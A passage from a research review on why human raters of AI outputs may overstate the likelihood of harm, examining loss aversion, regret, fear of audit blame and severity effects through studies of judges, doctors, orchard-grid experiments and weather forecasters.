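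Regret also depends on what people expect to find out. A year later, Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* discussed cases where nobody ever learns how the rejected option would have turned out. More recently, Bonanno's *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* analysed decisions after which a person learns the outcome but cannot tell exactly what the situation had been. A rater who hears nothing about an approved output is in much the same position, because the output may have hurt nobody or may have hurt someone who never complained.

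The two errors also differ in visibility. If a system blocks an output, nobody will see whether a user would have been fine, so a false alarm is hard to regret. A miss can end up in the news. Raters who think they might hear about a miss will therefore regret it more than a false alarm, even when the two do equal harm, but many raters have no reason to expect such news.

### Fear of blame

Blame, unlike regret, requires other people. In *Use of Acute Psychiatric Hospitalisation* (2021), mental health staff said they feared sending home a patient who then died or hurt somebody. They worried about internal reviews and the coroner's court, and the fear was worse for the last professional to have seen the patient. *Risks to the clinician of risk management* (2025) found that clinicians were similarly preoccupied with scrutiny. Participants in its focus groups also mentioned lying awake for several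 nights over a decision, which is closer to regret, so the two occur together in practice.

A general practitioner interviewed for *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty* (2025) could tell worry apart from probability, which is the distinction that matters most for labels. When an outside risk warning appeared during a consultation, the doctor said it had not changed the likely diagnosis, but "it still changes how you feel about the consultation". This is one interview, and other people may be worse at separating the two, or may not notice when they have failed.

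A rater's closest equivalent to a coroner's court is a quality audit. Suppose a labelling firm deducts three points when a rater passes a harmful output and one point when a rater flags a safe one. If the rater cares only about points, the cost ratio is 3 for both the stomach advice and the liver advice, because the deductions are the same for both. Fear of this audit would therefore inflate both labels equally. It would produce a severity effect only if the firm penalised misses more heavily for graver harms, or if raters believed that it did.

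An audit usually compares the rater's label with a reviewer's, which gives the rater a reason to predict the reviewer's answer instead of estimating the chance of injury. If reviewers tend to give severe harms higher likelihood ratings, a rater will learn to do the same, even without thinking about the harm itself.

If fear is greatest in the last person to see the patient, as the psychiatric interviews suggest, it should also be greater for a rater whose label alone decides what happens than for one of ten raters who decide by majority.

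### Loss-averse judges

Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, measured people's loss aversion and compared it with how they decided a case. The participants were 160 judges and judicial clerks in Switzerland and 247 members of the German public. They read about a man who claimed to have lent a friend 20,000 francs (euros in the German version) in cash. There was no contract, but the friend's bank statement showed a deposit of that amount on the same day, and a witness had heard him mention a loan. Participants marked on a slider how sure they were that the plaintiff's story was true, and decided whether to grant the claim. Then they said which of six coin tosses they would accept. In each toss they could win 6 francs or euros, and the possible loss ranged from 2 to 7 across the tosses. No money changed hands, because Schweizer could not make judges pay their losses.

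When the lender sued for payment, people who were 63% sure of his story were as likely to grant the claim as to reject it. Participants with higher loss aversion needed to be surer. For a 40-year-old male member of the court who was 55% sure, the estimated chance of ordering payment was about 47% with no loss aversion and about 25% with a coefficient of 4. Judging by how steeply that chance rose with certainty in Schweizer's model, the man with the higher loss aversion would have to be about 11 percentage points surer to make up the difference.

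So a person's own loss aversion can plausibly shift their threshold for a decision, even when somebody else's money is at stake. But Schweizer used stated belief to predict the verdict, and did not test whether loss aversion changed the belief. A loss-averse judge and a neutral one could both have set the slider at 55% and then decided differently. A harm likelihood label corresponds to the slider, and flagging an output corresponds to the verdict, so the study is evidence about when people flag an output but leaves open whether they inflate the probability of harm.

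The effect also made judges more cautious about acting. Granting the claim would have taken money from the defendant, so a loss-averse judge wanted more evidence first. Loss aversion could push a rater in either direction, because the coefficient doesn't determine which error the rater sees as the loss. A loss-averse rater who thinks of the injured user would want less evidence before flagging an output, while one who thinks of flagging as taking an answer away from the user, or a product away from the company, would want more.

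Schweizer makes a related objection to treating the defendant's loss as special. The lender also suffered a loss when he handed over the cash. Being repaid counts as a gain for him only if the reference point is the moment before the lawsuit.

There are other reasons for caution. Some participants read a version in which the alleged borrower sued for a declaration that he owed nothing. Granting the declaration would take nothing from anybody, so loss aversion should make it easier, but participants needed to be 86% sure before they were as likely to grant it as to refuse. Schweizer found no fully convincing explanation for this. Zamir and Ritov, who ran an earlier version of the experiment with Israeli trial lawyers, found no difference between the two kinds of lawsuit. Also, Schweizer's six coin tosses all had the same prize and mostly smaller losses, whereas Zeif and Yechiam saw loss aversion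 vanish for small amounts when gains and losses were arranged symmetrically.

When Schweizer asked the judges and clerks directly how sure the law required them to be, their median answer was 91%, far above the 63% threshold that fitted people's actual decisions. Asking raters how likely harm must be before they flag an output may be just as misleading about the threshold they actually use.

### Chagrin and stated probability

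Heckerling, Tape and Wigton (1992), in *Relation of Physicians' Predicted Probabilities of Pneumonia to Their Utilities*, addressed the question about labels more directly. They studied 52 doctors who ordered chest x-rays for 886 emergency patients and estimated each patient's probability of pneumonia before seeing the result. The doctors also rated missing a pneumonia and ordering an unnecessary x-ray on a scale from −50 ("worst thing I could do") to +50 ("best thing I could do"). The researchers called the difference between the two ratings the doctor's "relative chagrin".

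Doctors with more chagrin gave lower probability estimates on average (a correlation of −0.30), the opposite of what we would expect if chagrin inflated stated probability. *The Psychology of Patient Decision Making*, in the Interactive Textbook on Clinical Symptom Research, offers the sensible explanation that doctors who dreaded a miss ordered x-rays even for patients who probably had no pneumonia.

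If four patients have probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, a doctor who x-rays all four records an average of 25%, while a doctor who x-rays only the last two records an average of 40%, even though they agree about every patient. This kind of selection could have hidden some inflation, so the study does not rule it out. The study does show that chagrin was associated with lower stated probabilities, which counts against the assumption that fear of a miss must push the number up. An experiment with raters could avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same outputs.

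### Telling the reasons apart

All four reasons can push a label upwards, so a high label is not evidence for any particular one. But they differ in what should make the inflation grow or shrink.

| Reason | Whose stake | What to measure or change | Predicted effect on harm likelihood labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | The user's | How bad the harm would be | Labels rise with severity, and none of the three changes below matters |
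| Loss aversion | The rater's | Each rater's coefficient, from bets | Raters with higher coefficients inflate more |
| Anticipated regret | The rater's | Whether raters expect to learn of their misses | Raters who expect to learn inflate more |
| Fear of blame | The rater's | The penalties in the audit | Labels rise if misses cost more, and fall if false alarms do |

Telling raters about their misses also teaches them how often harm occurs, so the comparison should use labels given before any feedback, when raters know only that they will receive it. The feedback should also be private, because raters may otherwise fear blame as well as regret. An audit rule should keep the definition of harm unchanged, since a stricter definition would change the correct answer. A correlation between labels and coefficients would need to hold for direct probability estimates, because Schweizer's result already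 gives some reason to expect it for flags.

Raters may inflate their estimates for several reasons at once. If a rater responds to both the audit and the severity of the harm, for example, changing the audit would remove only part of the inflation.

### Whether "loss aversion" is the right name

The suspected effect is loss aversion in the strict sense only if raters with a higher λ inflate their judgments more; fear of a bad outcome is not enough. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters of AI outputs, and the nearest evidence, from the Swiss judges, is about thresholds. In the linear example, an average λ also has little effect on the gap between the liver advice and the stomach advice, because a rater with a λ of 1 would still produce most of it by caring about the user's liver.

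Other explanations of inflated estimates don't depend on loss aversion either. Nixon and colleagues suggest that doctors who overestimate the probability of disease may be including in their answers how bad a missed diagnosis would be. Nixon and colleagues assume only that undertreatment is worse than overtreatment, which can be true for a doctor who weighs gains and losses equally.

Losses may instead distort beliefs through memory. In *Behavior in motivational conflicts is determined by magnitude of potential outcomes* (Ben-Zvi Feldman, Dayan and colleagues, 2025), people played a game in which they could approach a door to win coins at the risk of losing some. In two of the studies, players later remembered losses as more frequent than they had been. If raters remember harmful outputs in the same way, they might sincerely overestimate how common harm is. λ would not measure this error,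 because it reflects how much a loss matters to someone, not how often they think it happens.

"Asymmetric loss" is a better name for the general idea, because it doesn't specify why a rater treats a miss as worse than a false alarm. "Loss aversion" should refer only to the part of the inflation that a rater's own loss-aversion coefficient predicts. There is no good estimate yet of how large that part is, and it may be zero.

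## Laboratory evidence that severity raises stated probability

Grave outcomes usually have a lower base rate, meaning they happen less often in general. Comparing a grave harm with a mild one therefore also compares a rare event with a common one, which is the main obstacle for experiments on severity. Liver failure, for example, is much rarer than an upset stomach. A rater who knew nothing else about the two pieces of advice would have good reason to think the stomach advice more likely to cause its harm. If the rater gave both the same number, severity might already have raised the liver rating from a lower starting point.

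People tend to overestimate how often rare things happen, and when a rare event is also severe, this can look like a severity effect. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, uses this to explain an older finding that radiographers overrated the chance that a growth was malignant. Malignant tumours are rare as well as frightening, so the overestimate may have had nothing to do with how bad cancer is. News coverage is another confound, because it makes accidents and fires seem more common than they are.

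Base rates even affect how people interpret a probability they are given. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* found that people assigned higher numbers to words such as "possible" when the event was common. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people recalled the numerical chance of catching malaria on a trip. They remembered a higher number if the trip was to Calcutta than if it was to Honolulu.

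### A doctor's "possibly"

Early work on severity relied on vague probability words, such as the doctor's "slight chance" in Weber's skin cancer example. That example comes from Weber and Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). The paper attributes the differences between people's answers to both severity and base rate, and also reports strong effects of context that neither explains.

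According to Harris, the severity effect also appeared reliably in only one set of four scenarios. In the gravest, someone considering a flu shot heard that it might have life-threatening side effects. The other three were about coffee and stomach trouble, a wart that might grow back, and a twisted ankle. Weber and Hilton also wrote their own scenarios, in which a doctor at an annual check-up mentions, say, a slight chance of an ulcer, but these showed no reliable effect. Harris's explanation is that the flu shot involves a decision and the check-up does not. That may be right, but giving up coffee is also a decision, and four scenarios are limited evidence.

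A neater way to avoid the base-rate problem is to keep the event the same and change only its consequences, as Harris and Corner (2011) did in *Communicating Environmental Risks*. Participants read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and gave the numerical probability they thought the phrase meant. They gave a higher probability when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island.

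In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert offer a rival explanation for the medical results. They argue that people know doctors soften bad news. "You will possibly go deaf" may mean that the doctor is unsure, or is fairly sure and wants to be kind.

In one study, 810 people in France imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia, and also that they would "possibly" go deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor was thinking. The best-matching percentage averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

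Participants then said whether the doctor was unsure or was being tactful. For deafness, 60% thought the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17% for insomnia. Those who thought the doctor was being tactful gave higher probabilities (74% for deafness and 71% for insomnia) than those who thought the doctor was unsure (55% and 57%). Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases, the severity effect disappeared, with average probabilities of 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

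This is good evidence that politeness explains much of the effect when a doctor gives bad news. It isn't conclusive, because participants answered the question about tact last, and someone who had already put deafness at 80% might have then decided that the doctor was being tactful. Politeness is also a less natural explanation for the island result, since a forecast about sea level is not news about the listener's own health.

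The politeness explanation hardly matters for raters. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that almost all the earlier research on this explanation was about people who receive bad news. The experiments relevant to raters are those in which participants estimate a probability from evidence.

### Poisoned apples

Harris's thesis contains seven such experiments on bad outcomes. Harris, Corner and Hahn published five of them in 2009 as *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*. The article left out Studies 4 and 5, the two that found no effect.

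In the first study, people saw a grid of 2,236 cells, each standing for an apple tree. Grey trees had good apples and yellow trees had bad ones. Half the participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit in the orchard despite his warnings. The other half read that the bad apples were sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. They did this for three grids, where yellow trees made up less than 5%, half, and more than 90% of the orchard.

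The right answer was the share of yellow trees, whether the apples were poisonous or sour. There were too many trees to count in a few minutes, so people had to estimate. The question was clearly about an event, not a policy.

People who read about fatal apples gave higher estimates for all three grids. Study 2 repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same result. Study 3 changed the colours and used grids with about 20%, 50% and 80% bad trees. It also made the two stories more alike by giving both a contaminated pesticide and a very concerned father, who worried about poison in one version and a horribly sour apple in the other. In the earlier studies, only the fatal version had mentioned pesticide or a worried father. People who read the fatal version still gave higher estimates in Study 3.

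The effect was small, however. Severity accounted for 9% of the variation between people's average estimates in Study 1, 4% in Study 2 and 2% in Study 3 (partial eta squared of .09, .04 and .02). The thesis's test statistics imply that the fatal apples raised the average estimate by about 4.9, 2.6 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively.

### Whether anyone can act on the number

Studies 4 and 5 used a different story, in which a bomber was running out of fuel and had to release its bomb somewhere within a circle on a map. The bomb would explode if it landed on the ground but not if it landed in the river. The ground was either a crowded city or empty fields. Participants estimated the chance that the bomb would land on the ground.

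This time severity made no difference. Harris wondered whether this was because the map had continuous areas, whereas the orchard had separate trees. Harris therefore laid a grid over the map in Study 5, but severity still had no effect.

Studies 4 and 5 were not very sensitive. If the true effect had been as large as in Study 2, Study 4 would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and Study 5 a little more than an even chance. But the differences in both were close to zero, and Harris looked for a reason.

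The proposed reason was that the farmer has some control over the outcome, since he might still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas the bomb will fall whatever anyone estimates. If people raise their estimates to guard against a harmful underestimate, they have no need to do so when the estimate cannot affect what happens.

Study 6 tested this with the fatal apples alone. In one version, the farmer had tried everything and could do nothing more. In the other, he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter, and he asked the participant for an estimate to help him decide. Estimates were about three points higher on average in the version with the fence. The difference disappeared for the grid with more than 90% bad trees, where estimates had little room to rise.

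This is the best evidence that control matters, but only the fence version gave the farmer a choice to make and had him ask for the participant's advice. Either change could have raised the estimates. Study 6 also had no sour apples, so it can't show whether being asked for advice raises estimates of mild outcomes too.

Study 7's design could settle that. Participants read that the Royal Air Force needed a site for training pilots and that debris might fall on the land below. For some the land was a crowded town, and for others it was uninhabited wasteland. In the version with control, the air force was considering the site and asked for the participant's estimate. In the version without control, it had no other site and didn't ask for an estimate. Harris predicted that, of the four groups, only participants who read about the town in the version with control would give higher estimates.

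| Study | Story | People analysed | Comparison | Partial eta squared | Implied difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchard | 73 | Fatal or sour apples | .09 | 4.9 |
| 2 | Orchard | 100 | Fatal or sour apples | .04 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Orchard | 227 | Fatal or sour apples | .02 | 3.2 |
| 4 | Bomb | 61 | City or fields | .001 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Bomb | 110 | City or fields | .004 | 1.2 |
| 6 | Orchard, fatal apples only | 192 | Decision or no decision | .03 | 3.1 |
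| 7 | Falling debris | 205 | Town or wasteland | .02 | 2.5 |

The last column follows from the thesis's test statistics and group sizes, which for Studies 4 and 5 give only the size of the difference and not its direction. (The statistics for Study 3 imply that the analysis covered 208 people and not 227, but that barely changes the result.)

The averages in Study 7 were roughly as Harris had predicted. However, Harris's account requires severity to matter more when there is a decision than when there isn't, and the interaction between severity and control, which tests this directly, was not significant.

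Harris relied on more specific tests, one of which contains a misprint. The thesis reports that severity raised estimates in the version with control, with an F of 2.51 and *p* below .05. F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and with this many people an F of 2.51 gives a *p* of about .11, which is not significant. The number is probably a *t* mislabeled as an F. When only two groups are compared, *t* is the square root of F, and a *t* of 2.51 gives a *p* of about .01. The thesis's other figures support this reading, since they imply a *t* of about 2.4 if the four groups were of equal size.

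Severity probably raised estimates when there was a decision to make, but it had no significant effect when there wasn't. An effect can be significant in one condition and not in the other even when its size hardly differs between them, so a test of the interaction is needed to tell whether having a decision to make changed the effect of severity.

Harris's other test, which compared the predicted pattern with all four averages, was clearly significant (F = 10.17), but it doesn't isolate the interaction either. Severity and control each raised estimates overall. If the test compared the one group predicted to stand out with the other three, those two effects would have produced an F of about 5.8 and a *p* of about .02 without any interaction.

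If control matters, severity should inflate labels more when the labels determine whether an output is blocked than when they only go into a dataset.

### Where the number goes up

Harris divides the process of stating a probability into three stages, in which people gather and select evidence, form an internal estimate from it, and then report a number. Severity could affect any of these stages. If it affects only the last, a rater could privately believe 10% but write 15%, and better instructions might recover the sound belief. If it affects an earlier stage, the rater may actually come to believe 15%, leaving no sound belief to recover.

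Harris rules out the first stage because all the evidence was on the screen throughout. If people had looked more carefully because a child's life was at stake, their estimates should have been more accurate, but they were less accurate. For the half-yellow grid, people who read about sour apples were close to the truth, and those who read about poison went above it. For the grid with less than 5% yellow trees, the sour-apple group in Studies 1 and 2 averaged 13%, and the poison group went higher still.

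That resolves the point about care, but another worry about the first stage remains. People can't take in 2,236 trees at once. If poisonous trees draw more attention than sour ones, people might look at more of them and sincerely conclude there are more. Tracking where people looked would help settle this.

Of the other two stages, Harris thinks the effect more likely arises in the internal estimate. Participants who got in touch after the studies only wanted to know how accurate they had been, which would be odd if they had exaggerated on purpose. Harris also cites a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese, in which buyers and sellers of a used truck wrote down their guesses about the other side's limit. The guesses were too optimistic, even though the other side never saw them and participants had no reason to pretend. When the real limits were revealed at the end, some participants still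 believed their guesses and concluded that their opponents were lying.

Those people had plainly convinced themselves, but they were guessing prices rather than probabilities, and their errors were optimistic. None of the seven studies separates what people believed from what they reported. Harris admits that the question is hard to settle.

### Fear, surprise and arousal

The obvious alternative to Harris's account is fear. Lerner and Keltner found that frightened people were more pessimistic about the future, and a story about a poisoned child is frightening. Harris replies that fear usually goes with a lack of control, so it should have raised estimates most when the farmer could do nothing, and Study 6 found the opposite. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the story without control was more frightening. Advising a father on an electric fence that might hurt his daughter could be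 more upsetting than hearing that he has run out of options.

Base rates more clearly fail to explain the result. Sour apples are far more common than lethal ones, so anyone who let real-world experience affect their answer should have given the sour apples the higher estimate.

Surprise also predicts the opposite effect. Teigen and Keren found that when an outcome depends on someone's actions, people are more surprised by a bad result than by a good one. If people give lower probabilities to outcomes that would surprise them, control should have lowered the estimates for bad outcomes, but it raised them.

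Another possibility is that high stakes of any kind make an outcome feel more likely. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that people mistake their own arousal for a sign that something will happen, which would raise the judged probability of good outcomes as well as bad ones. De Molière and Harris (2016) failed to replicate Vosgerau's results, and their combined analysis favoured no effect.

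Consistent with that failure, four further studies in Harris's thesis used the same kind of visual display with desirable events, and none found that desirability affected the estimates. In 1995, Bar-Hillel and Budescu similarly found wishful thinking in only about 30% of some 1,300 probability judgments. High stakes alone therefore don't seem to be enough to change probability estimates.

Harris argues that the theory predicts the null results for good outcomes, because underestimating the chance of something good does no harm. Weber disagrees, and her view seems more natural, since someone who underestimates their chance of getting a job may not apply for it. If that counts as a harm, the null results are harder for the theory to explain.

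An older experiment found the reverse of a severity effect. Pruitt and Hoge (1965) showed people 24 flashes from two lights and asked how likely it was that the next flash would come from light A. A flash from light A could win or lose them up to 50 cents, and the more it would cost them, the less likely they rated it. Harris suspects that participants did not believe a researcher would take their money, which is plausible but hard to check sixty years later.

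### Dice, counters and a five-pound note

In a later paper, *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) tested whether people think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. They found no sign of this, but they also compared bad outcomes with neutral ones, which allowed them to test for a severity effect.

In one experiment, 389 Americans answered two questions online. The first was about the chance of throwing at least two sixes in four throws of a die, where the thrower would either lose $100 to a rich and very rude stranger or lose nothing. The second was about a container that would fall from the air onto a map of underground water channels, holding either a poison that would kill thousands if it reached the water or a harmless substance that would slightly change the taste. Participants gave higher estimates for the bad outcomes, and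 the effect did not differ significantly between the two questions.

In another experiment, which used real money, a researcher on a London campus described a game to 200 people. A player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, one of which is red, and puts it back after each draw. In the version with money, a player who drew the red counter even once would lose £5. Participants put the chance of drawing it at 45.7% on average when £5 was at stake and at 37.2% when nothing was.

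That gap of 8.5 points is larger than any in the orchard experiment. This may be because people can see roughly how many trees are yellow but find it hard to combine four draws in their heads, so they were less certain and severity could affect their estimates more. The correct answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so in this case the higher estimates, from people who were thinking about a loss, were also the more accurate ones.

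Harris's account of control does not easily explain the container and counter results, because nobody could use an estimate to change where the container landed or which counter came out of the bag. The container story is also very similar to the bomb story, in which severity had no effect. Readers might imagine that someone could still cancel the drop or decline to play the game, but it is not obvious why they would imagine this for the container and not for the bomb.

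The result with the counters also changed when Harris and colleagues repeated the experiment. Many participants had tried to hand back the £5 after winning, which suggested they had never thought of it as theirs. In the repeat, participants received the money in a separate part of the procedure, in an envelope with a statement that it now belonged to them. The 189 people whose answers were kept showed no overall severity effect, but severity interacted with whose money was at risk. People who could lose their own £5 gave higher estimates than people judging another player's chance of losing £5.

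The team has no specific explanation for the change and attributes it to chance, because a joint analysis found no significant difference between the two experiments. They may be right, but chance could just as easily have inflated the 8.5-point gap in the first experiment as hidden a similar gap in the second.

### Size and robustness

Pooling the three orchard studies gives a severity effect of a little over 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just under 2 to about 5. If the same shift applied to the liver advice, a label of 10% would become about 13%. This shift is well below the ten-point gap in the earlier example with linear costs, but the rater in that example was much less certain than someone looking at a grid. At a cost ratio of 9, a shift of 3 to 5 points would require a person's belief about the share of bad trees to have a standard deviation of only about 2 to 4 points,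 which is plausible for someone judging by eye.

The effect is probably real. It appeared in three versions of the orchard, in the debris story and in two of the three later experiments, and the designs rule out base rates as an explanation much better than the work on doctors' phrases did. Still, the results in Studies 2, 3 and 7 were only just significant, with *p* values between .04 and .05, and the largest effect came from one of the smallest samples. Harris was involved in all of these experiments. The analysis also left out 27 of the 100 participants in Study 1, mostly under rules meant to catch careless or duplicate answers, and 39 of the 100 in Study 4.

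The evidence that control plays a role is much weaker. Study 6 supports it, Study 7 is inconclusive, and the results with the container and the counters are evidence against it. A rater who sees no use for a label may therefore still state a higher probability when the harm is more severe.

Severity was also not the largest source of error in the orchard experiment. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, people who had read only about sour apples, with no life at stake, put the chance at 13%, an overestimate of at least 8 points.

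## Forecasters and clinicians who rate likelihood at work

The people in the orchard studies had no training in estimating probabilities by eye and little reason to care about the answer. Weather forecasters and doctors judge likelihood for a living, sometimes with lives at stake, so they are a better comparison for paid raters. Forecasters are especially close because many record their judgments in a few ordered categories, much as raters do.

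Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, ran two studies with 363 weather professionals and trainees in Southeast Asia. Both concerned impact-based forecasting, which warns of what the weather will do, such as flood homes, as well as how much rain will fall. The World Meteorological Organization's grid for these warnings has four rows for the likelihood of the impact (very low, low, medium or high) and four columns for its severity (minimal, minor, significant or severe). A forecaster ticks one cell, and its colour, from green to red, gives the warning level.

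Participants read about an impact and its numerical likelihood, such as 60–80%, so they did not have to estimate it. They then clicked on the grid cell they would choose. If the two axes are independent, as the grid implies, a 60–80% chance of a severe impact belongs in the same row as a 60–80% chance of a minor one.

The right row was sometimes unclear. The UK Met Office treats 10–30% as very low and 30–50% as low, but some forecasts gave a range of 20–40%, which straddles the two. The team varied the ranges partly to prevent forecasters from applying a memorised conversion. A forecaster could defend either row for a single warning, so a severity effect here means that forecasters choose the higher row more often when the impact is worse.

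### Results by country

In the pilot study, 113 participants in Indonesia and 37 in the Philippines each rated dozens of combinations of impact and likelihood for heavy rain. Participants in the Philippines put worse impacts in higher likelihood rows, but severity made no reliable difference in Indonesia.

The main study had 213 participants in four countries, about seven in ten of whom prepared forecasts. It mainly compared ten warnings from each person about severe impacts with ten about minor ones, and both sets had the same mix of likelihoods. This time severity had an effect in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines.

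| Country | People in main study | Severity effect in pilot | Severity effect in main study | People who gave severe impacts higher likelihoods in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 84 | No | Yes | 61% |
| Malaysia | 23 | Not in pilot | No | 52% |
| Philippines | 32 | Yes | No | 47% |
| Vietnam | 74 | Not in pilot | Yes | 79% |

Random variation alone could put nearly half of a group in the last column, so the figures for Malaysia and the Philippines show very little. The figure for Vietnam is much harder to explain by chance.

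Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language explains the difference, because participants in Malaysia and the Philippines took the survey in English, which was not their first language. But the Filipino participants in the pilot also took it in English and showed the effect, while the Indonesians took it in their own language and did not. The samples from Malaysia and the Philippines were also small. In the Philippines, the recruitment email for the main study mistakenly included the research questions, so some participants may have known what the researchers were looking for.

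The Indonesian result in the pilot may have a simpler explanation. Judging by the columns they chose, the Indonesian participants saw less difference in severity between the impacts than the Filipinos did, so severity gave them less reason to put one flood in a higher row than another.

This led the team to look at perceived severity, meaning the column each participant clicked on. In both studies and in every country, participants who chose a more severe column also tended to choose a higher likelihood row. This result is more consistent, but it is a correlation, and the influence could run the other way, since a forecaster who reads that a flood is 90% likely may start to think of it as more serious. The comparisons between impacts that the researchers had chosen are better evidence, and they showed a severity effect in three of the six national samples.

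The effect was the same size whether participants had never seen the grid or used it at work, so familiarity with a rating form may not be enough to stop severity from affecting the likelihood answer.

### What a separate severity axis changes

In the orchard studies, participants could convey danger only by giving a higher probability. The forecasters could convey it by choosing the severe column, yet many of them also chose a higher likelihood row. So the lack of another way to express severity isn't the only reason people inflate likelihood. Adding a severity question to a questionnaire may therefore not be enough to stop severity from affecting the likelihood answer. However, the forecasters gave both answers with a single click, so they may have blended them more easily.

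That single click also set the colour of the warning. In parts of the grid, a forecaster who wanted a redder warning for a severe flood, perhaps to make people act, would have had to move up a row as well as across. Liefgreen and colleagues raise this possibility and report that additional analyses showed it was not a key driver of the effect.

Base rates are a harder problem. Severe impacts are rarer than minor ones, and people may judge a likelihood as high or low relative to how often the event usually happens. Liefgreen and colleagues give the example of a 40% chance, which is high if the usual chance is 20% and low if it is 60%. A forecaster who thinks this way would put a severe flood in a higher row than a minor flood with the same probability, even if the damage had no influence on the rating. Base rates worked against the severity effect in the orchard studies, but here they could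 produce it. The team mentions unpublished work in which the effect remained when the researchers changed only the consequences of the same weather event, which suggests that base rates are not the whole explanation.

Harris thought that severity probably affected people's internal estimates in the orchard experiment, before they reported a number. The forecasters were given the probability, so severity could affect little except how they reported it. They had some room to imagine a value nearer the top of the range they were given, but the study makes it more plausible that someone can hold a sound belief about likelihood and still record an inflated category.

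### Whether forecasters know they do it

After the main task, participants saw a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood and had to choose a warning for a severe impact with the same low likelihood. One option moved the tick to a more severe column but kept it in the same likelihood row, and the other also moved it up to a higher likelihood. Only 17% of participants in Malaysia, 19% in Indonesia, 19% in the Philippines and 32% in Vietnam chose the option that raised the likelihood.

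In Vietnam, about a third of participants endorsed a strategy that appeared in the warnings of more than three-quarters. Liefgreen and colleagues point out that these figures don't necessarily conflict. A forecaster who raises the row for three out of ten severe impacts would show the effect overall, but could still honestly prefer to leave the row unchanged in a given case.

A better test compares what each participant said they would do with what they had done. Participants rated how often they would use each strategy, on a scale from always leaving the likelihood alone to always raising it. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with their own earlier warnings (r = 0.03).

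The self-reports were not very consistent either. In written answers, 71% of respondents said they would never raise the likelihood for the warning in the question. But on the rating scale, which covered similar situations, only 23 of 179 (13%) said they would always leave the likelihood unchanged.

Liefgreen and colleagues caution that they did not design these questions as a proper test of self-knowledge. A score based on twenty clicks is also noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the forecasters' answers did not predict their behaviour, much as the Swiss judges' stated standard of proof was a poor predictor of their verdicts. Asking raters whether severity affects their likelihood labels would probably not identify the raters who are affected.

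### Readers of warnings inflate again

The same participants then took the role of the public. They saw eight warnings placed on the grid, one with a minor impact and one with a severe impact for each level of likelihood, and gave the percentage they thought each warning implied. Overall, they gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones at the same level of likelihood.

The results again differed by country, with the effect appearing at all four likelihood levels in Indonesia and Vietnam, only at medium and high in Malaysia, and at none in the Philippines. People who had put severe impacts in higher rows did not seem to allow for another forecaster doing the same.

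Severity can therefore raise a likelihood estimate twice, first when a forecaster turns a number into a category and again when a reader turns the category back into a number. If an engineer reads a rater's "high" the same way, the label for the liver advice could be further from the rater's original belief than the label for the stomach advice.

Some of the rise in such a chain may have nothing to do with severity. Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024), in *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, passed probabilities through five to seven groups of people, who alternately turned words into numbers and numbers into words. The probabilities rose along the chain for severe events, events that were not severe, and good events. They favour the explanation that talking about an event draws attention to the possibility that it will happen. This doesn't explain why forecasters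 gave higher percentages to severe impacts in the same row, but it does mean that anyone who blames severity for an inflated label first needs a comparison with a mild event.

In some countries, the severity of an earlier forecast also affected later judgments of likelihood. In eight of the scenarios, participants issued one warning three days before the event and another 24 hours before. The final forecast was always for a significant impact with a high likelihood, but the first had been for either a minor or a severe impact. Participants in Indonesia and Vietnam chose a higher final likelihood when the first forecast had been severe. Liefgreen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be sensible, since an earlier forecast can still carry some information. Issuing an earlier warning did not, however, make the severity effect larger.

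### Tumours and other diagnoses

The medical evidence is older and harder to interpret, mainly because doctors estimate the probability of real diseases, which differ in many ways besides severity. The finding that radiographers overrated malignancy comes from Wallsten's *Physician and Medical Student Bias in Evaluating Diagnostic Information* (1981), a reanalysis of Fryback and Thornbury's data on suspicious areas in kidney x-rays. Each area could be a malignant tumour, a benign cyst or a normal variation.

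Levy and Hershey's *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2008) raises the objection that such tumours are also rare. To see how much rarity alone could explain, suppose 5% of suspicious areas are tumours, 45% are cysts and 50% are normal variations. An unsure radiographer might shift each estimate a fifth of the way from these figures towards an even three-way split. The estimates would then be about 11%, 43% and 47%, so the estimated probability of a tumour would more than double even if fear of cancer had no effect. Separating the two explanations would require a diagnosis that is equally rare but harmless.

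Harris applies the same objection to experiments from the 1980s in which weather forecasters overestimated the probability of severe weather. The objection is weaker against the study by Liefgreen and colleagues, because they gave their forecasters the probability.

Doctors also overestimate how likely more ordinary diseases are. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009), doctors at an outpatient clinic put the probability of pneumonia too high, although they responded sensibly to differences between symptoms and seemed to use base rates correctly. Shading would look roughly like this, because it would raise the estimates while preserving the differences between patients. But any other cause of high estimates could leave the same pattern.

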